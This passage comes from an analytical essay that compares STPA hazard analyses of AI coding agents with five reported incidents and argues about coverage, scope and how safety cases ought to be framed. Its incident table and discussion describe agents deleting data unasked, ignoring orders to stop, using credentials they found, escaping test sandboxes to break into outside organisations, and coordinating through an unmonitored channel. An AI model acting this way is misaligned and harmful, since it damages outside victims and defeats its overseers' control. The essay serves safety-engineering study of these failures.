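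A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also seems to show the other kind of delay. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Those dates don't show which command the agent sent or what access it had, so the case doesn't meet the inclusion rules and has no verdicts here.

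The coding-agent analysis has no control action for informing victims. Some of its recovery constraints require the company to "remediate identified harms", which could be read to include informing them. The same paper's STECA covers reports to the regulator but not to the people harmed. Late notification of victims would therefore be "outside the structure".

It is missing from the tables because there is no proof that it contributed to either set of break-ins, but it may have contributed to the breach of Hugging Face. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. If OpenAI had noticed and reported this, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' warning that agents were using its users' credentials. OpenAI reports no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July breach, but a user's exposed credential played a part in both.

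### A limit of scope or a failure to look

Carlucci and colleagues' treatment of outsiders' losses is easy to defend. They said whose losses they were analysing and why, and they presented the work as exploratory. Many of their constraints would protect outsiders anyway, since an agent that can't leave its sandbox can't break into Hugging Face. The breach also caused OpenAI some of the six losses they did analyse, such as damage to its reputation and loss of control over its own infrastructure.

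In STPA, the losses determine what the analyst looks for next. If the list of losses had included "damage to systems that belong to someone else", the obvious hazard to derive from it would have been that an agent under test can reach such systems. None of the eight published hazards covers this. An analyst who started from that hazard would probably ask who checks the connection, who stops the run and who warns the owner. The published analysis does not address warning the owner. Carlucci and colleagues also define loss of control partly by "serious organisational or societal harms", so a list of purely organisational losses leaves out the societal harms in their definition.

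Hugging Face could carry out an STPA of its own systems, but it has no control over OpenAI's sandboxes. If every AI developer counts only its own losses, the harm to Hugging Face appears only in the analysis of a company that can't prevent it. Counting only the developer's losses was a reasonable and openly declared limit for a research paper, but it would be a mistake for a developer to adopt it in its own safety work.

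Barrett and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover the agents' influence on one another. They state that they haven't yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents or systems where no single controller exists. The message board had several agents and no single controller, so the omission is a stated limit of the paper's scope.

Carlucci and colleagues gave no such warning about their STPA, and they had more reason to include the problem. Their sources describe agents that called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and a developer that expects models to discover unmonitored channels. They even mention a research system in which agents in separate sandboxes share their findings by design. Yet they assume in their model that structural barriers limit communication between agents, and they never examine what happens if those barriers fail. STPA requires analysts to assume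 the worst about such safeguards, so they should have examined this case under the method's own rules.

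## What the matches say about coverage

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis of a coding agent in June 2026. Across the five failures compared so far, the analysis anticipated 17 of 32 causal elements, a coverage of 53%. It covered four more only in general terms and missed three that fall inside its structure. The remaining eight fall outside that structure. The last column of this table gives the matching entry or, for the 15 elements not anticipated, what the analysis lacked.

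| Failure, and when it became public | Causal element | Verdict on the June 2026 analysis | Matching entry, or what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Development work used the live database. | Outside the structure | Controlled process |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's credentials could change live data. | Anticipated | UCA-3.1 |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent acted against repeated instructions. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1 |
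| Replit, July 2025 | Nobody had to approve each command. | Covered only in general | Control action |
| Replit, July 2025 | Potential: the task seemed to need a database change. | Anticipated | GLS-9 |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Potential: compaction removed the instruction to wait. | Missed inside the structure | Entry in an empty cell |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The agent deleted emails when asked only for suggestions. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1 |
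| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The agent had an unneeded power to delete. | Anticipated | UCA-3.1 |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The agent carried on after three orders to stop. | Anticipated | GLS-23 |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The user could not stop it from her phone. | Anticipated | UCA-1.1 |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The user had tested it only on a small inbox. | Covered only in general | Entry in a filled cell |
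| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | The agent's credential for staging did not work. | Missed inside the structure | Entry in a filled cell |
| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | The agent looked for another credential and used it. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1, GLS-33 |
| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | A token for the whole account was in a readable file. | Anticipated | UCA-3.1 |
| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | The agent deleted a volume unasked. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1 |
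| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | The cloud provider deleted it without delay. | Outside the structure | Outside party |
| PocketOS, 25 April 2026 | Potential: the backups were on the same volume. | Outside the structure | Controlled process |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. | Covered only in general | Entry in a filled cell |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | The package store let agents exchange messages. | Outside the structure | Controlled process |
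| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | Agents recruited and directed one another. | Outside the structure | Controller |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | Agents left the test and broke into Hugging Face. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1 |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | Responders let the run continue. | Anticipated | UCA-4.1 |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI restarted the tests too early. | Covered only in general | Control action |
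| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | Monitoring was too narrow to catch the attack in time. | Anticipated | UCA-4.3a |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | The victim had flaws and exposed credentials. | Outside the structure | Outside party |
| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | The test machines could reach the internet. | Anticipated | UCA-3.1 |
| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other. | Outside the structure | Controller |
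| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | The prompt said there was no internet access. | Missed inside the structure | Entry in a filled cell |
| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | The prompt did not limit where to search. | Anticipated | GLS-9 |
| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | The agents attacked real organisations. | Anticipated | UCA-7.1 |
| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | Nobody watched closely enough to stop the runs. | Anticipated | UCA-4.1 |
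| Anthropic's tests, 30 July 2026 | The victims had weak passwords. | Outside the structure | Outside party |

Three of these failures were public before the analysis appeared, and it anticipated 10 of their 17 elements (59%). The other two became public afterwards, so they test foresight, and the analysis anticipated 7 of their 15 elements (47%). Leaving out the three "potential" elements changes overall coverage only slightly, from 17 of 32 (53%) to 16 of 29 (55%).

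The two earlier analyses came out before every failure here except Replit's, so the other four failures, which together have 27 elements, can show how much the researchers anticipated. Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) anticipated five of the 27 elements, and Doshi and colleagues (January 2026) anticipated none. All five are about overseers who stop an agent too late, fail to stop it or put it back into service.

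### Where the coding-agent analysis fell short

Each gap needs its own repair.

| What was missing | Elements | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An outside party | 3 | Assume the worst about it, count harm to it as a loss, and add a safeguard on the company's own side. |
| A controlled process | 3 | List everything the agent's commands can change, including storage and shared tools. |
| A controller | 2 | List everyone and everything that can instruct the agent or supply its surroundings. |
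| A control action | 2 | Compare the model with what staff do in an ordinary week. |
| An entry in a filled cell | 4 | Write several contexts for each cell. |
| An entry in an empty cell | 1 | Require an entry or a written reason for having none. |
| A loss scenario | 0 | Ask people who know how agents fail to review the causes. |
| A link between entries | 0 | Check every scenario against every unsafe control action. |

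The company can't fix strangers' passwords, so the gaps for outside parties don't mean that it should have modelled those passwords. But STPA's worst-case rule only helps with these gaps if the analysis counts harm to outsiders as a loss. STPA allows this, since Leveson and Thomas include "damage to objects outside the vehicle" in their sample list of losses.

People at the companies concerned perform both missing control actions, approving a command and restarting an agent. The same paper's STECA, a search for gaps in published descriptions of a system, does include a person who approves commands. Carlucci and colleagues recommend running STECA before STPA, but for practical reasons they ran the two in parallel. If they had run STECA first, they would already have identified the approver when they drew the STPA control structure, although they might still have left that person out to keep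 it simple.

The gaps in filled cells were more surprising. The table of unsafe control actions has 28 cells, one for each combination of seven control actions and four types. An attentive reader will notice the nine empty cells, but only one of the 15 gaps is in an empty cell. Four are in cells that already have an entry.

Three of those four gaps are in the cell for chat commands that do harm when given. Setting the agent a task counts as a chat command because the model includes no other way for the engineer to instruct the agent. The cell's only entry describes an engineer who sends commands while the agent is working normally. It needed three more entries, for a command that contains a false statement, one that sets an impossible task, and one that sets a bigger job than anyone has tested. The fourth gap is next to UCA-3.1, which covers overly broad permissions but not missing access.

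The whole table has this weakness, because the analysts nearly always stopped after one context. Sixteen of the 19 filled cells contain a single entry, and the other three each contain one for "too early" and one for "too late".

The last two faults in the repair table have a zero because coverage doesn't measure them. A failure counts as anticipated if it matches one unsafe control action, even if the analysis gives no sensible cause for that action. For example, the PocketOS deletion counts as anticipated, although no scenario type covers finding a credential and GLS-33 has no link to UCA-7.1. Checking all 35 scenario types against all 22 unsafe control actions, 770 pairs in total, might take one person two days. This is probably the repair that takes the least work.

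### How little the percentage proves

OpenClaw and PocketOS have 12 elements between them, of which the analysis anticipated seven, or 58%. Suppose those 12 were a random sample from a large population of causal elements. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate what share of the whole population the analysis would anticipate. With p as the observed share, n as the number of elements and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

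(p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

For seven matches in 12, this gives a range of about 32% to 81%. Twelve elements are too few to show whether an analysis misses most of what goes wrong or fairly little. Using all 32 elements narrows the range to between 36% and 69%.

Even if an analysis missed none of the 12 elements, its true miss rate could still be more than one in five. An analysis with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)¹² chance of missing none of them, which is still 5% when m is about 22%. With 32 elements, the chance would fall to 5% at a miss rate of about 9%.

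These calculations assume that the elements are independent, but they aren't. UCA-7.1 (commands beyond the scope of the task) matches all five failures, and UCA-3.1 matches four. If both failed a decoy test, nine matches would disappear and coverage would fall to eight in 32, or 25%. That is below the interval's lower bound, because a Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for how generously someone matched failures to those two UCAs.

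Five of the eight remaining matches concern people who can't stop an agent, don't stop it, or stop it too late. This fits the paper's emphasis on oversight.

The sample also isn't random, since it favours failures that companies described in detail. A percentage doesn't reflect severity either. The missing delay at PocketOS's cloud provider and the size of the inbox Yue had tested her agent on each count as one element.

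### Warnings that have not come true

Only five of the 22 unsafe control actions matched anything in the five failures. This doesn't show that the other 17 were false alarms, or that the analysis is right less than a quarter of the time.

An entry in an STPA table describes something that could happen and would be hazardous, without giving a date or frequency. Five failures are far too few to show that such an event can't happen. Some entries also describe events that wouldn't make the news. For example, someone might lose an afternoon's work because a safety team shut down an agent that was working normally.

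*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters, describes a blind spot in every study of risk reduction. An accident proves that a system could fail, but a period without accidents doesn't prove that failure is impossible.

Calling an entry a false alarm requires showing that its context can't arise or that no hazard would follow. Engineers can sometimes do this by inspecting the system, for example confirming that an agent has no route to the live database. Testing gives weaker evidence. If agents ran 300 times in a suitable test environment and never did what the entry describes, the rate in that environment would probably be below 1%, but a company with thousands of sessions a day would still want the entry in its analysis.

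### Method, analyst or scope

No one analysed the systems that failed. Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary AI developer, whereas PocketOS serves car rental firms and OpenClaw was sorting one person's email. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI developers, but their agents broke out during security tests, not while doing the companies' own coding.

Applying a coverage figure from one agent deployment to another is risky because the two may differ in important ways. Kroll and colleagues give an example from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough to support its use in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem in the new aircraft differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

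A miss in the table therefore has at least three possible explanations: STPA may be bad at finding that kind of cause, the analysts may have overlooked it, or they may have left it out on purpose.

The harm to other organisations is a matter of declared scope, while the agents that directed other agents look more like an oversight.

The backups on the deleted volume may show a limit of STPA. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control structure shows who can send which information to whom, but it doesn't usually capture physical relationships such as proximity between components. A backup stored on the same disk as the original is a problem of physical proximity. An analyst could still find it by asking what else a deletion would destroy, but would have no reason to ask based on the control structure diagram alone.

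The message board in OpenAI's package store is harder to classify. In the handbook, an arrow in the control structure represents a channel that the designers will create, and nobody designed this one. That partly excuses the analysts, although their own sources contained warnings about unmonitored channels.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Several teams would analyse the same real deployment from the same documents, in the same amount of time and without conferring. If every team left a gap that another method could find, the cause would probably be STPA. If only some teams left it, the difference would be due to the analysts. The organisers could then widen the boundary for half of the teams, and any remaining gaps that closed would be due to scope. Finally, the teams would seal their analyses and wait to see what went wrong in that deployment.

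### Filling every cell

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) contains something close to the first part of that experiment, with language models as the analysts. Its software, Constitutional Meta-STPA, creates a slot for every cell and requires the model to fill it or give a reason for leaving it empty. The paper calls this "completeness by construction", which is a fair description of the table itself.

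Five models used the software to analyse an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. All five models had the same instructions and descriptions. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183.

Both models had dealt with every slot. But each model wrote its own losses, hazards and control structure before the software created any slots, so a model that thought of fewer controllers had fewer slots to fill. A model could also answer "not applicable" more often. Two analysts can therefore fill every slot and still produce very different lists. A longer list isn't necessarily better, so Claude's 183 rows don't mean its analysis was four times as good.

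The software also analysed its own design. The researchers had derived eight safety principles for tools of this kind, such as logging every call to a model, and searched the analyses for signs of each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together found three of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 found all eight.

The description of the system also made a difference. A 66-word description of the tool led to four of the principles, and a 490-word version with the same components led to all eight. The short version never mentioned that several models vote on the results, so the analysis didn't cover the voting. A 227-word version led to only three principles, so length can't be the whole explanation. The search relied on keywords, which favours longer analyses, and its results agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments of the same texts (kappa 0.39). The contrast between the pairs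 of models is more convincing than any single count.

A filled slot can also hide a fault. In eight cases, DeepSeek-V3's response was cut off, and the software entered "not applicable" and recorded the problem. Someone who read only the finished table would mistake these entries for considered judgements.

Requiring each cell to have an entry or a reason for leaving it empty would still have drawn attention to the nine empty cells in the coding-agent analysis, including the one where the lost OpenClaw instruction belongs. It would not have helped with the other 14 gaps, which were in cells that already had an entry or involved something the table had no row for.

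Constitutional Meta-STPA doesn't claim to find every hazard. One of its rules requires each analysis to state that it isn't exhaustive, and an automatic check looks for words such as "complete". The paper also says that no practising safety engineers have yet scored the method's output, and that the method can miss failures specific to a field.

Carlucci and colleagues are similarly careful, calling their scenario types candidates and warning that using a language model to draft them may have skewed which ones they considered. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as an exploration of one simple kind of control loop, which leaves out, for example, AI systems that alter their own training and controllers that are part human and part AI. None of these papers was presented as a complete list, so the misses don't refute them, but they do count against citing such a paper as proof that the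 hazards of agents are now known.

### The case for working from the top down

Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims for STPA. They write that it covers all potential causal factors because it includes software and human operators, and that it can reveal "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only once a system was running. In every comparison that they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more.

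The STPA Handbook argues for working from the top down, starting with losses. Any accident has to involve one of a few hazards, whatever set it off, so the analyst can begin by listing only those. Starting with components would mean imagining every way that each could fail, and then every combination of failures. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because people can see what is missing from a short list. The analyst adds detail later by refining each hazard and each part of the control structure.

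This is a good argument, but it depends on the initial lists of losses and controlled processes being right. If no loss mentions other people's systems and no controlled process holds the company's data, careful work in later steps won't recover them. Comparisons with older methods don't settle the matter either, because STPA can find more than a fault tree does and still miss a great deal.

Some of the misses may come from a departure from STPA as its developers teach it, rather than from the method itself. The handbook says that a hazard should describe the state of the whole system and shouldn't refer to individual components, because naming causes at this stage makes it easy to overlook other causes later. Several of the eight hazards for the coding agent arguably break that rule. For example, "The agent has more permissions than its task requires" is about one component and reads like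 a cause of something worse. A hazard about incomplete records, like the invented shop's, would have followed the advice better and led the analysts to consider databases and backups.

Kroll and colleagues also favour this family of methods. They call STAMP, the theory behind STPA, a useful tool for AI and agree with Leveson that extra controls can make a system safer if engineers derive them from an explicit model. But an analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst chose, and they warn that the more detailed the frame, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes is safe.

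They don't measure how often people make that mistake, so it remains a warning, though a believable one. The logic-checked analysis by Doshi and colleagues is the most rigorous of the three compared here, yet it anticipated none of the 27 elements. This isn't a contradiction, because the proof covered only one small agent, but a manager who remembered just "formally verified" could easily feel more reassured than the proof justifies.

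How finished an analysis looks is weak evidence about which controllers the analyst forgot. An analysis with 183 unsafe control actions and no blanks looks more finished than one with 22 and nine visible gaps, but either could be missing controllers.

Kroll and colleagues suggest assigning people to attack safety claims and giving them the information and authority to make their objections count. They warn that without these, a critic may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. In an STPA analysis, such a critic is probably most useful at the start, to question the losses and the control structure before anyone has filled in a table.

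### What a safety case could say

The 53% figure describes 32 related elements from five hand-picked failures, so it doesn't show that the analysis covers 53% of agent failures in general. The matches also can't show that STPA has identified all the hazards, a claim that is false as far as anyone can tell, since observation can only disprove it.

Coverage doesn't give a probability of harm either. A company would need about 30,000 independent three-month deployments without unacceptable harm to support the RobotCorp safety case's limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence from experience alone. Engineers can use an STPA analysis to justify adding safeguards and to decide what to test, but it can't replace those deployments as evidence for the limit.

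As Kroll and colleagues put it, a safety claim ranges over all the states that the analysts foresaw, and it depends on their assumptions and their model. A defensible safety case would state those limits openly. It would also list the misses instead of giving a percentage, because a reader can check whether somebody has dealt with each one. RobotCorp might write:

> This hazard analysis covers the coding agent as we deployed it on the date above, with the tools, credentials, people and outside services listed in the first annex. It addresses the losses in the second annex, which include damage to other organisations' systems. For each control action and each type of unsafe control action, we recorded the contexts we considered or our reason for recording none. A separate team compared the analysis with the public failures in the third annex, which lists every cause we missed and what we did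 about it. There may be hazards we have not identified, and we do not use this analysis to estimate their probability. We will revise it whenever the agent gains a tool, a credential or a new model, and whenever a failure elsewhere has a cause the analysis does not include.
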